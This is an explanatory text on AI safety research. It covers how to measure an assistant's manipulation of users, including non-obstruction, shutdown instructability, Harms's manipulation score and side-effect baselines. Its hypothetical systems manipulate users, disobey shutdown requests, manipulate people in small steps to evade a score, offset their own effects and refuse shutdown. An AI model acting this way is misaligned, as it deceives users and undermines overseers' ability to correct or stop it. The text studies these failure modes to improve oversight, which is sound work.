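| Balanced comparison | 0.4 | Pitching either plan |
| Pitching A | 0.8 | Pitching B |
| Pitching B | 0.8 | Pitching A |

The assistant's abilities are the same in every row. An assistant that already pitches A has more performative power because it could undo its current effect and then push equally far in the other direction. As long as the available policies stay the same, changing which one is current can at most double or halve performative power, for the same reason that any two algorithms lie within $2P$ of each other.

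An analyst who considers a narrow action set can miss much larger effects. Suppose the assistant pitches A to everyone, which raises the share of people picking A from 50% to 90%. If the analyst considers only new wordings that work equally well, the assistant's performative power is zero. A platform could also shift people by 40 percentage points gradually, through 20 updates that each move them 2 points in the same direction. An analyst who considered only the next update would never find a power above 0.02.

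The baseline also affects how large a result sounds. Google's current page reduces clicks by 38% compared with a page without an overview. If the current page is the baseline, removing the overview increases clicks by 61%. Either way, the difference is 0.23 clicks per search.

Performative power therefore measures how far a platform could move people from where they are now. To measure how far it has already moved them, the analyst has to include an algorithm that doesn't steer in the comparison. For an assistant, that might mean staying silent, but a search engine can't do the same because it has to put some result first.

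## Measuring manipulation against a system that does nothing

One way to measure an assistant's influence is to compare what people do after hearing from it with what they would do if it did nothing. Two proposals from AI safety research build this *inaction baseline* into their definitions. Under Alex Turner's 2020 condition of *non-obstruction*, switching a system on must not make a person less able to reach any goal in a given set. In 2024, Max Harms proposed a manipulation score that combines a person's loss of power with the change in their values.

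### Non-obstruction

Turner, who also devised the measure of corrigibility described earlier, argues that people would want to be able to correct an AI system because they can't say exactly what they want. They therefore need a system that won't get in their way, whatever their goal turns out to be.

He describes a goal $P$ as a function that gives every outcome a payoff. The person has a plan for pursuing that goal, $\mathrm{pol}(P)$, which reflects her abilities. Her *attainable utility* for the goal, written $V$, is the payoff she can expect if she follows the plan. A system with policy $\pi^{AI}$ is non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if, for every $P$ in $S$,

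$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi^{AI}).$$

Turner illustrates this with a small game. If the AI stays off, a person can choose between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, it chooses for her and can also provide pancakes. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs, and one that always picks donuts obstructs everyone who prefers dogs. To obstruct nobody, the AI has to let the outcome depend on what the person does.

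In the two-plan example, the possible goals are getting plan A and getting plan B. The baseline is 0.7 for both, because that is how often people get the plan they want if the assistant stays silent.

| What the assistant does | Chance of getting A, if she wants A | Chance of getting B, if she wants B | Whom it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a balanced comparison | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nobody |
| Pitches A to everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | People who want B |
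| Pitches A to everyone, weakly | 0.6 | 0.4 | Everybody |
| Pitches to each person the plan she wants | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nobody |

The weak pitch obstructs even the people who want A, since 70% of them would have got it without any help. The strong pitch helps people who want A, but under Turner's condition a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure of power it can, which is why the pitch for A could count as an increase in power there.

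The last row passes even though customers are following a sales pitch. Turner accepts this kind of result because his condition covers only what people can achieve, not how the system affects it. He suspects that "manipulation" is too vague to define directly, and expects a good theory to deal with it indirectly, by ruling out the losses that harmful manipulation causes.

A system that people can correct may still obstruct them, since a fast system could do its damage before anyone had time to step in. A system can also be non-obstructive without being correctable. Turner imagines an AI that nobody can correct because it goes into hiding, but that obstructs nobody because it returns the little energy it used and later destroys itself.

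The result depends on which goals the analyst includes. If the only goal in the set is getting plan A, the strong pitch passes. But every AI system obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI, so Turner leaves out goals like that. He also allows for a tiny loss and limits the calculation to a reasonable period, such as a year.

The result also depends on the person's abilities. Suppose the assistant buries an honest comparison in forty pages of small print. Customers would choose well if they read all of it, but real customers might give up and choose no better than before. One critic of the proposal pointed out that if we assume people always pursue their goals competently, a system can pass the test while leaving traps for anyone who makes a mistake.

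### What would happen if the system were off

Another reader objected that people rarely do nothing when an AI system is off. They might restart it or switch on a very similar one, and their prospects would then be almost the same whether the first system was on or off. The replacement could also be worse. Turner himself had noticed an extreme version of this, in which a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, so a system that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive.

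The same thing can happen with the two plans. Suppose that customers who get no help from our assistant go to a rival's, which pitches A to everyone. The baseline is then 0.9 for people who want A and 0.1 for people who want B, so our assistant can also pitch A to everyone without obstructing anybody. If it instead kept customers away from the rival and then stayed silent, it would raise the chance that people who want B get it from 0.1 to 0.7, but it would obstruct the people who want A, whose chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

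Turner replied that he meant the baseline to cover what people could achieve if they pursued their goals with their own abilities for a limited time, perhaps a month, and not everything that might follow from leaving the system off. On this reading, the baseline in our example goes back to 0.7, because the rival no longer counts. But the baseline is then no longer a prediction of what would happen without the system, and the analyst has to decide which kinds of outside help to leave out.

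The critic who worried about people's mistakes also thought it wrong to rule out every small sacrifice of one goal for another. Suppose people are pursuing one goal in a way that serves a second goal only 40% as well as possible. A system might know of an alternative that is 99% as good for the first goal and far better for the second. If telling people about it would slightly reduce what they could achieve on the first goal, a non-obstructive system could not tell them.

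After talking to Turner, the critic agreed that a small margin would handle the likely cases. For example, the test could require that people keep at least 98% of what they could attain without the system. An assistant that gave people a 0.69 chance of getting A and a 0.95 chance of getting B would fail the strict test but pass this one, since 98% of 0.7 is 0.686. The assistant that protects people from the rival would still fail, because 0.7 is only 78% of 0.9.

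Turner's broader defence is that he intended non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what we want from AI systems, not as a rule for training them. This answers objections about what a system would do if it optimised for the condition, but it doesn't help an analyst choose a baseline when applying the condition to a real assistant.

### Requests to shut down

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses non-obstruction as a formal version of human control. It applies the causal influence diagrams described earlier to a setting where a person can ask a system to shut down. The example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users value the conversation, and half would be better off without it. The payoff is 1 if the conversation continues with a user who values it, −1 if it continues with one who doesn't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The chatbot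 can manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what would be good for her, and it can then obey or disobey her request.

| What the chatbot does | Payoff if she values the conversation | Payoff if she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulates her and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates her and does the reverse | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a baseline of 0, the second policy obstructs people who don't value the conversation. The third policy obstructs nobody, even though the chatbot manipulates every user and then disobeys her, because the results are the same as if it had done neither.

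Carey and Everitt propose a stricter condition, *shutdown instructability*, which the third policy fails. It has three parts:

- The system is *obedient*, which means that it always shuts down when the person asks it to.
- The person is *vigilant*, which means that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if the system continued.
- The system is *cautious*, which means that shutting it down would not leave her with an expected payoff below 0.

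They prove that a system with all three properties never has an expected payoff below 0. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient system complies. She therefore does at least as well as she would after a shutdown, and caution ensures that the expected payoff after a shutdown is not below 0.

Caution is meant to rule out a system that makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never want to turn it off. Suppose our assistant deletes a customer's notes about the plans, so that without its help she would now have only a 0.5 chance of choosing well. If it then raises that chance to 0.6, it looks useful compared with an assistant that falls silent after the deletion, but her chance is still 0.1 lower than if she had never switched it on.

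Shutdown instructability restricts manipulation only where it affects whether the person asks for a shutdown when she needs one. *Human Control* acknowledges that this leaves room for other forms of manipulation. For example, a chatbot could meet all three conditions and still manipulate its users into switching political parties.

### Power that runs through a person's actions

Harms's score separately measures whether a system has changed what a person wants, which non-obstruction does not do because it treats her goal as fixed. Like Turner, Harms was trying to define corrigibility, and he had to deal with manipulation because a system that can talk people out of correcting it is not really open to correction.

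He started from the idea that manipulating someone is roughly the opposite of giving her power. In his view, a person has power over some part of the world if her values affect it *through her actions*. He illustrated this with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time.

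At first the servants are incompetent. They ignore everything except her orders, and they bring the dish she ordered only 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. She gets pizza 64.5% of the time and cake and broccoli 17.75% of the time each, so the average value of her meals is 44.5.

Harms works out how much of this is due to her orders by comparing it with what she would have got if she had ordered according to other values, picked at random. Each dish would then be equally likely, and the average value to her would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. The difference, 31.2, is her *local power*. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her own orders would get her an average of 70, and her local power would rise to 56.7.

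Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her true preferences from her body language and always bring her favourite. She gets pizza every time, which is the best result so far. But her local power is 0, because her orders make no difference to what she gets. These servants would still satisfy non-obstruction, since she gets what she wants.

In symbols, let $v$ be the person's values and $x$ her environment. Let $v'$ be a second set of values, picked at random from a fixed distribution $Q$. Then

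$$\mathrm{localPower}(x,v)=\mathbb E\big[v(d)\big]-\mathbb E\big[v(d')\big].$$

Here $d$ is the outcome if she acts on her real values $v$, and $d'$ is the outcome if she acts on $v'$. In both cases the rest of the world responds as if her values were $v'$. Servants who rely on body language therefore see the signs of $v'$ both times and bring the same dish, which is why the difference is 0. A person's *power* is the average of her local power over all the values she might have, weighted by $Q$.

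The distribution $Q$ gives more weight to simpler values and does not depend on what people want. Harms fixed it in advance because otherwise a system could increase people's measured power by making their values more random.

To apply the measure to the two plans, suppose the plan a customer wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and that the two preferences are equally likely under $Q$. If the assistant stays silent, she gets the plan she wants with probability 0.7. If she had acted on a random preference, the probability would have been 0.5, so her power is 0.2. The comparison raises her power to 0.4, and the pitch for A reduces it to 0.

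These figures are half the earlier responsiveness scores (0.4, 0.8 and 0). The two measures agree here because a customer's choice completely determines which plan she gets. Both also fail to detect some steering. If the assistant works out which plan each customer wants and pitches her that one, her power is 0.4, the same as after an honest comparison. Under Harms's measure, servants who bypass the queen's orders get no credit, but an assistant that gets the same result by influencing the order gets full credit.

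### From power to a manipulation score

Harms then compares a system with one that follows the *null policy*, $\pi_0$, which is the policy of doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{empowerment}(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{power}\mid\pi\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{power}\mid\pi_0\big].$$

Empowerment here is a change in power, so it can be negative, unlike the empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues defined, which is a channel capacity. With silence as the null policy, the comparison has an empowerment of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the pitch for A has 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

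A system that maximized only empowerment would brainwash people if reshaping their values were the best way to make them more powerful. As with Heitzig and Potham's measure, changing what a person wants does not reduce her power. Harms therefore added a second quantity, the *similarity* between the values people have under the system's policy and the values they would have under the null policy. Similarity is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

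One way to calculate similarity uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the distance used earlier to calculate channel capacity, but with natural logarithms. For each possibility, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and then average these logarithms using the first distribution:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Similarity is then $e^{-D}$. Harms's score for manipulation is

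$$\mathrm{manipulation}(\pi)=\frac{1+\max\big(0,\,-\mathrm{empowerment}(\pi)\big)}{\mathrm{similarity}}-1.$$

A system that neither reduces people's power nor changes their values scores 0. The score rises if the system does either, and rises further if it does both.

Suppose an advertising campaign increases the share of people who prefer plan A from 0.5 to 0.9, and people's choices follow their preferences just as well as before. Nobody has lost any power, so the top of the fraction is 1. The divergence is

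$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368,$$

which gives a similarity of $e^{-0.368}=0.69$. The manipulation score is 1/0.692 − 1 = 0.445.

| What the system does | Empowerment | Similarity | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a balanced comparison | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitches A, without changing what people want | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Changes what people want, without reducing their power | 0 | 0.69 | 0.445 |
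| Does both | −0.2 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The pitch's score depends on the scale we use for payoffs. If we value the wanted plan at 100 and the other at −100, the range in the queen example, the pitch scores 40 while the campaign still scores 0.445. So we can't conclude from these scores that changing people's preferences in this way is about twice as bad as the pitch.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula compares what people want with what they would have wanted otherwise, but doesn't account for how the change came about. Suppose there is no advertising campaign, and the assistant truthfully tells people that the company behind plan B will double its prices next year. Anyone choosing a plan would want to know this. If it increases the share of people who prefer A from 0.5 to 0.9, the manipulation score is again 0.445.

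Harms pointed out this problem himself. He wrote that the similarity term would discourage a system from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even through something as harmless as discussing the history of philosophy. He knew of no better formula and used this one as a stopgap for simple examples.

He had originally wanted to give a system a large fixed penalty for any manipulation. But almost every action has some tiny chance of changing someone's values, so almost every action would have received the full penalty. He instead proposed scoring corrigibility as empowerment multiplied by similarity. The balanced comparison scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A system that increased people's power by the same amount but also shifted their preferences from 0.5 to 0.9 would score 0.14.

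When empowerment is negative, additional influence can improve the product. The pitch for A scores −0.2 if it leaves preferences alone, but −0.14 if it changes them as well. A system that maximised the product would choose neither version, because doing nothing scores 0, but the product can't be used to rank harmful systems.

### Where the score goes wrong

A commenter on Harms's proposal noticed that a system with this objective might refuse to protect people from *other* manipulators. Suppose that, without the system's help, an advertiser would increase the share of people who prefer A to 0.9. If the system blocks the advertiser, the share stays at 0.5, which is now a departure from the baseline. The divergence is

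$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=0.511,$$

so the similarity is 0.6 and the manipulation score is 0.67. The system would score 0 if it let the advertiser carry on. The score for preventing the shift is even higher than the 0.445 for causing it, because the divergence depends on which of the two distributions comes first.

Harms agreed, and thought the system also couldn't give people general tools for protecting themselves. In the extreme, if someone else prevented the advertising, the system might have to manipulate people on the advertiser's behalf, so that their values ended up where they would have been if the system had done nothing.

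A system might also undo its own good influence. Suppose a person becomes more generous after discussing ethics with her assistant, and is glad of it. The change lowers the similarity score, and the assistant could raise the score again by making her as selfish as she would have been without its influence. Harms warned that his formula might lead to this kind of brainwashing.

He found another problem when he considered longer periods. If an AI system did nothing for months, its owners would presumably replace it with one that worked, and the replacement might change people's values. The null policy would then lead to changed values, and the original system would come under pressure to change them in the same way. If the replacement would have moved the share preferring A to 0.9, a system that left it at 0.5 would score 0.67 for manipulation, and one that copied the replacement's influence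 would score 0. The problem also reinforces itself, because if systems copy the influence their replacements would have had, a replacement becomes more likely to influence people too.

Turner's readers raised the same difficulty about switching off one system and turning on another. A bad replacement makes Turner's condition too easy to meet, because almost anything is an improvement on it, whereas in Harms's score it makes the replacement's bad influence a target.

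The commenter who had asked about other manipulators also felt that Harms's proposal had lost its original appeal. Corrigibility was attractive partly because people might be able to build a safe system without first working out what human values are. But if a corrigible system must not manipulate anyone's values, somebody has to define such manipulation, which seems to require understanding values after all. Harms conceded that his formula requires the system to understand at least roughly what people value, so that it can avoid disturbing those values. He still thought this was less demanding than giving a system the right values from the start.

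### Limiting the comparison to the present

Harms shortens the period during which the imaginary system does nothing, so that we no longer have to imagine a world in which it never did anything. He describes an AI that acts normally except that, every minute, it has a one in $10^{30}$ chance of freezing for that minute. To judge what it does now, we compare people's values with what they would be if it had just frozen.

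This avoids the replacement problem, since nobody replaces a system because it paused for a minute. It also allows the system to defend people. For example, the assistant can set up a filter if a customer asks for protection against the advertiser. A minute's pause at any stage of the work would barely change what she wants, so the assistant's score stays close to 0, even if her preferences after a year are very different from what they would have been without the filter.

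The same feature lets a system manipulate people slowly and still score low. Suppose a system moves the share of people who prefer A from 0.5 to 0.9 in 20 steps of 2 percentage points, and the baseline for each step is where the last one ended. The 20 manipulation scores add up to about 0.02, compared with 0.445 for the same shift in a single step. Smaller steps would reduce the total further, because the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the step size.

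Harms had other reasons to concentrate on the present. When he gave every moment equal weight, a system once told to make paperclips might keep making them after the person changed her mind, because it would still be serving her earlier self. It might also refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive her future selves of a powerful servant. But he suspected that looking only at the present might also be too extreme. He suggested that the system should mainly empower the person as she is now, with an additional penalty for manipulating her past or future selves. Such a penalty might cover the 20 small steps, but he did not work out the details.

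Harms doesn't recommend training an AI system on any of these formulas. They are incomplete and would be impossible to calculate for a realistic system. He would rather train it to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, starting with uncontroversial ones, because he trusts people more than an equation to spot manipulation in a concrete case. The commenter who criticised his formula worried that such a collection would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that nobody could be sure which one the system would learn.

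### Counsel and manipulation

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn similarly to the human brain, argued that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of formula. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for what Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, calls a "True Name", a definition precise enough to keep its intended meaning when a very capable system optimises for it. Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would be useful in building safe AI.

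Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own, but everything people want has causes, including their biology, their upbringing and what others have told them. Byrnes argues that the better a system can predict how people will respond to what it tells them, the less use it will have for a concept that depends on ignoring those causes.

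He adds that people often call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI system that followed this usage could gradually change people's standards while classifying everything it did as counsel.

Byrnes then reviews the existing proposals. He thinks Harms understated how bad the stopgap was, because even plain facts can change what people want. Keeping a system's overall impact small doesn't help either, since good advice can change someone's goals as much as manipulation can. He also considers comparing people's conclusions with those they would reach after ideal reflection, but he doesn't know how to give an AI system such an abstract aim.

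The proposal Byrnes likes best is that a system should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. In our example, this would allow the comparison and rule out an assistant on commission. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI systems to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, including those about the dangers of AI. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and keeps looking for a better explanation, and Byrnes doubts that a system could do this without caring what the student comes to believe. Since beliefs and desires are closely connected, the system would also be influencing the student's desires.

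Harms replied that he does want a system to avoid using a series of true facts to change people's *terminal* values, the things they care about for their own sake. He sees no harm in facts that only change someone's plans, such as the fact that a shop is closed. But the system should not tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs in order to make him care more about pigs, unless it needs to counteract some other influence.

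This helps with the news about plan B's prices. Few people care about a phone contract for its own sake, so the news would leave their terminal values unchanged and not affect the similarity score. But a lie about the prices would leave those values unchanged too, so it could only affect the part of the score that measures power. And some people would want to hear the truth about pigs even if it changed what they cared about.

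Byrnes added a note that his claim about facts might be overstated, but he still found the distinction too abstract to build into the kind of AI he studies.

Wentworth replied that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody has found it. He thinks a general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and passing these to different parts of itself. A part working on one problem could often do better by taking over the other parts and making them work on it too, but a mind whose parts did this all the time would never finish anything complicated. Since general intelligence is possible, its parts must have some way of working together without manipulating one another. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't show what that way is.

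Byrnes doubts that the brain has such separate parts. He compares making a plan to looking at a large painting, where you focus on one area but remain aware of the rest. Someone in a hurry to dry a wool sweater still remembers that she wants to look nice in it, so she doesn't put it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answers that people do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agrees but thinks they usually notice afterwards and learn from it. The only lesson he sees for AI is the obvious one, that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would bother the supervisor.

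Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the solution might not apply to people and AI systems. The parts of a mind serve the same overall goals, which determine when one part may redirect another, but a person and an AI system may share no such goals.

Other readers thought Byrnes had given up too much. One argued that "wanting" doesn't require an uncaused will, because we can define it as a system's tendency to move things toward a target, as a thermostat does. Another suggested that an adviser is counselling if the result depends on whom it is talking to, and manipulating if everyone ends up with the same answer. This is the same test as in the blue shoes example, and it has the same problem with true warnings.

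## Why doing nothing is an imperfect baseline

Non-obstruction and Harms's score both compare a system with one that does nothing, and both run into difficulties over what would happen if the system did nothing. Researchers had already met some of these difficulties with robots. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't knock over a vase, but its designers can't list everything it might damage. They can instead penalise it for changes its task doesn't require, but they must then decide what to compare the changed world with.

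### Three baselines from research on side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the system's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

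- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the system began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing from the outset.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action.

To see how these differ for people, suppose half of all customers prefer plan A at first. Without the assistant, recommendations from friends would raise the share to 60% in a month, and it would then stay there. The assistant promotes A during the first month and raises the share to 80%. In the second month it either stays silent, which leaves the share at 80%, or persuades people away from A until the share falls to 60%.

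| Baseline | Influence in month 1 | Influence in month 2 if it stays silent | Influence in month 2 if it talks people back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 30 points | 30 points | 10 points |
| Inaction from the outset | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

The starting-state baseline counts the ten points that came from people's friends as the assistant's influence. If we trained the assistant to keep the measured influence low, it would have a reason to stop friends from recommending the plan. Researchers call a system *clingy* if it prevents other people's effects on the world as well as its own. Carroll and colleagues reject a person's initial state as a baseline for similar reasons. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed.

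The inaction baseline leaves out what friends would have done anyway, but it encourages *offsetting*, in which a system cancels its own effects to return to the baseline. An assistant that had earned its commission in the first month could remove the penalty in the second by talking people out of what it had told them. It would have this incentive whether it had persuaded them with lies or a good explanation. Harms's worry about an assistant that makes a generous person selfish again is a case of offsetting.

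Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated both problems with a simple learning program in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a person. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three ways of measuring deviation, the program took the sushi off the belt, which stopped the person from eating it. In another, the program earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it fell off and broke. The stepwise baseline prevented both behaviours.

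A few versions avoided the vase problem without the stepwise baseline because they penalised only irreversible losses, and moving a vase off a belt is reversible. The same rule would be too lenient for influence on people, since someone could in principle reverse most changes of mind by persuading the person back to their earlier view.

The stepwise baseline counts the assistant's promotion once, in the month when it happens, and then treats the result as normal. If the assistant lied in the first month, leaving the lie uncorrected in the second counts as no influence, while correcting it counts as 20 points of new influence. An analyst can recover the earlier effect by keeping a running total, but only if small steps add up under the chosen measure. They barely add up under Harms's score, which is why his one-minute pause, a stepwise baseline, allowed slow manipulation.

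Some influence is also delayed. A remark in January may change nobody's mind until March, when the stepwise baseline already includes the remark. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delays by comparing two imagined futures, one in which the system takes the action and one in which it does nothing instead. The system does nothing afterwards in both futures, so any later difference comes from that one action. This works for a vase on a conveyor belt, whose path is easy to predict, but for people it requires forecasting what they would come to think over several months, with and without a single remark.

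None of this settles who is responsible for what people do in response to the system. Suppose the assistant persuades a customer, who then persuades her sister. If we count the sister's change of mind against the assistant, it has a reason to keep the two from talking. If we treat the customer's decisions as entirely her own, the assistant can escape any penalty by getting people to do things for it. This is a loophole in research on side effects, and in a measure of manipulation it would leave out the manipulation itself.

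### Silence and withdrawal

A robot that does nothing leaves the vase as it was, but an assistant that does nothing can change what someone believes. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The assistant shows a warning in nine out of ten dangerous cases and otherwise shows nothing. If she knows this and no warning appears, she should lower her estimate of the danger to about 1%:

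$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9\times1}=0.011.$$

Now suppose the assistant avoids dangerous subjects, so it fails to answer in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. The same silence should then raise her estimate to 50%. What she should infer from silence depends on what the assistant would have done in other situations.

Even an assistant that *never* answers can mislead a user who doesn't know that it never answers. Its silence carries no information, but if she is used to getting warnings, she will take the silence to mean that the medicines are safe. Measured against this null policy, a true warning would look more influential than it was, because we would be comparing it with her mistake.

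Another possible baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the system on, an option that Krakovna and colleagues attribute to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. This differs from a silent assistant because the user might ask a pharmacist instead. Recommenders have more possible baselines. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. A platform could appear to polarise its users compared with one of these baselines and to calm them compared with another.

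Doing nothing also has different consequences once someone relies on the system. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a winding road. If the system did nothing at any point, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the system is not penalized for spilling the coffee while driving. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

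Relying on the assistant can also lower the baseline, as deleting a customer's notes did in the earlier example. Suppose customers have let the assistant choose their plan for years and would now do no better than chance without it. Half of them would then get the right plan whether the assistant stayed silent or pitched A to everyone, so the pitch seems to do no harm.

If the assistant used to give these customers a balanced comparison and one day stops, the share who get the right plan falls from 90% to 50%. Measured against an inaction baseline that starts that day, stopping scores 0 because the assistant's behavior matches the baseline. A company that cuts off a chatbot that lonely people depend on would get the same score.

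### When someone else would have done it

The rival that made non-obstruction too easy to satisfy can also hide the assistant's influence. If the rival would have pitched A whenever the assistant stayed silent, 90% of customers would have picked A anyway, so the assistant's pitch scores 0 instead of 0.4. If the rival pitches A first while the assistant waits, the rival's pitch also scores 0. By this measure neither has influenced anyone, although 40 in every 100 customers picked A because somebody pitched it.

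Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, when one cause produces a result before another can. It is a familiar problem in the theory of harm, where the usual test is whether a person would have been better off without the act. Two formal definitions of harm from 2022 deal with pre-emption in similar ways.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though the cannonball would have done so without it. Their definition of a cause lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we change the event in question. If we remove the heart attack but keep the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of death.

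*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead separates the causal paths by which an action affects someone. In its example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by preventing Eve's theft. The paper counts only the direct path, and by that standard Alice harmed Bob.

Either method restores the assistant's score of 0.4. The rival did not in fact make a pitch, so we keep its silence fixed and ask what customers would have done if the assistant had been silent too.

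But this can go wrong when the assistant acts *because* of the rival. Suppose the assistant makes a weak pitch for A, after which 60% of customers pick A and nobody listens to the rival. The assistant has moved 10 customers in 100 towards A if the comparison leaves out the rival, but has kept 30 in 100 away from A if the comparison includes it, so the two methods give opposite directions for the assistant's influence.

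Richens and colleagues argue that both kinds of answer are legitimate, and that the causal structure alone doesn't determine which one we want. They compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob before a better thief can take two with a marksman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model, yet people tend to think that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman didn't harm the captive. They count only the direct harm in the thief's case but include the prevented torture in the marksman's. Similarly, an assistant might exaggerate a risk to keep someone away from a fraudster, or sell her a mildly bad investment before the fraudster can sell her a worse one, and the numbers could be the same in both cases.

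Beckers and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing harm from *strict harm*. An act that causes a bad outcome but prevents a worse one can be harmful without being strictly harmful. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a safety fence, injuring its passenger, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer can argue that the car had no better option, but the passenger can reply that it should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the vehicle. If we add that option to the model, the harm becomes strict. Whether harm is strict therefore depends on which alternatives we include, just as performative power depended on the action set.

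Keeping facts fixed can also lead us to blame someone who seems blameless. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. If we keep fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The definition from Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. An assistant that failed to warn a customer would be blamed in the same way, even if a warning would only have sent her to a different fraudster.

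### Default actions and default outcomes

Solving pre-emption still leaves the choice of what to compare an act with, and the two accounts of harm make this choice differently. Richens and colleagues use a *default action*, which need not be doing nothing. If a person's outcome is $y$ after action $a$, and $\bar a$ is the default action, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\big(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y\big)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\},$$

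where $y^*$ runs over the outcomes she might have had under the default, and $U$ is the value of an outcome to her. The formula leaves out cases where she would have done worse under the default, so one person's gain can't hide another's loss.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second.

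We can apply the formula to the pitch for plan A if we value the right plan at 1 and the wrong one at 0. The exact harm depends on how each person would have reacted to different messages, so the probabilities give only a range for the harm.

| Default action | Share who get the right plan under the default | Expected harm of pitching A |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Balanced comparison | 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
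| A rival's identical pitch | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row assumes that every customer reacts to the two pitches the same way. If the balanced comparison is the default, even silence causes harm between 0.2 and 0.3.

Whether doing nothing is a reasonable baseline depends on what we expect of the assistant. Richens and colleagues point out that Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. The default is then that he gets his clubs, rather than nothing. Similarly, silence seems a fair default for a salesman's assistant, but giving advice seems a fairer one for an adviser whom the customer has paid. Richens and colleagues think any question about harm contains a default, often unstated, and that analysts should choose one to suit the question.

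Beckers and colleagues instead set a level of well-being called the *default utility*. An act harms someone if she ends up below that level and the act caused that outcome rather than a better one. Refusing to tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't. If the default for our customers is the right plan, the pitch harms everyone it causes to pick the wrong one, but it harms nobody if customers are entitled to expect nothing.

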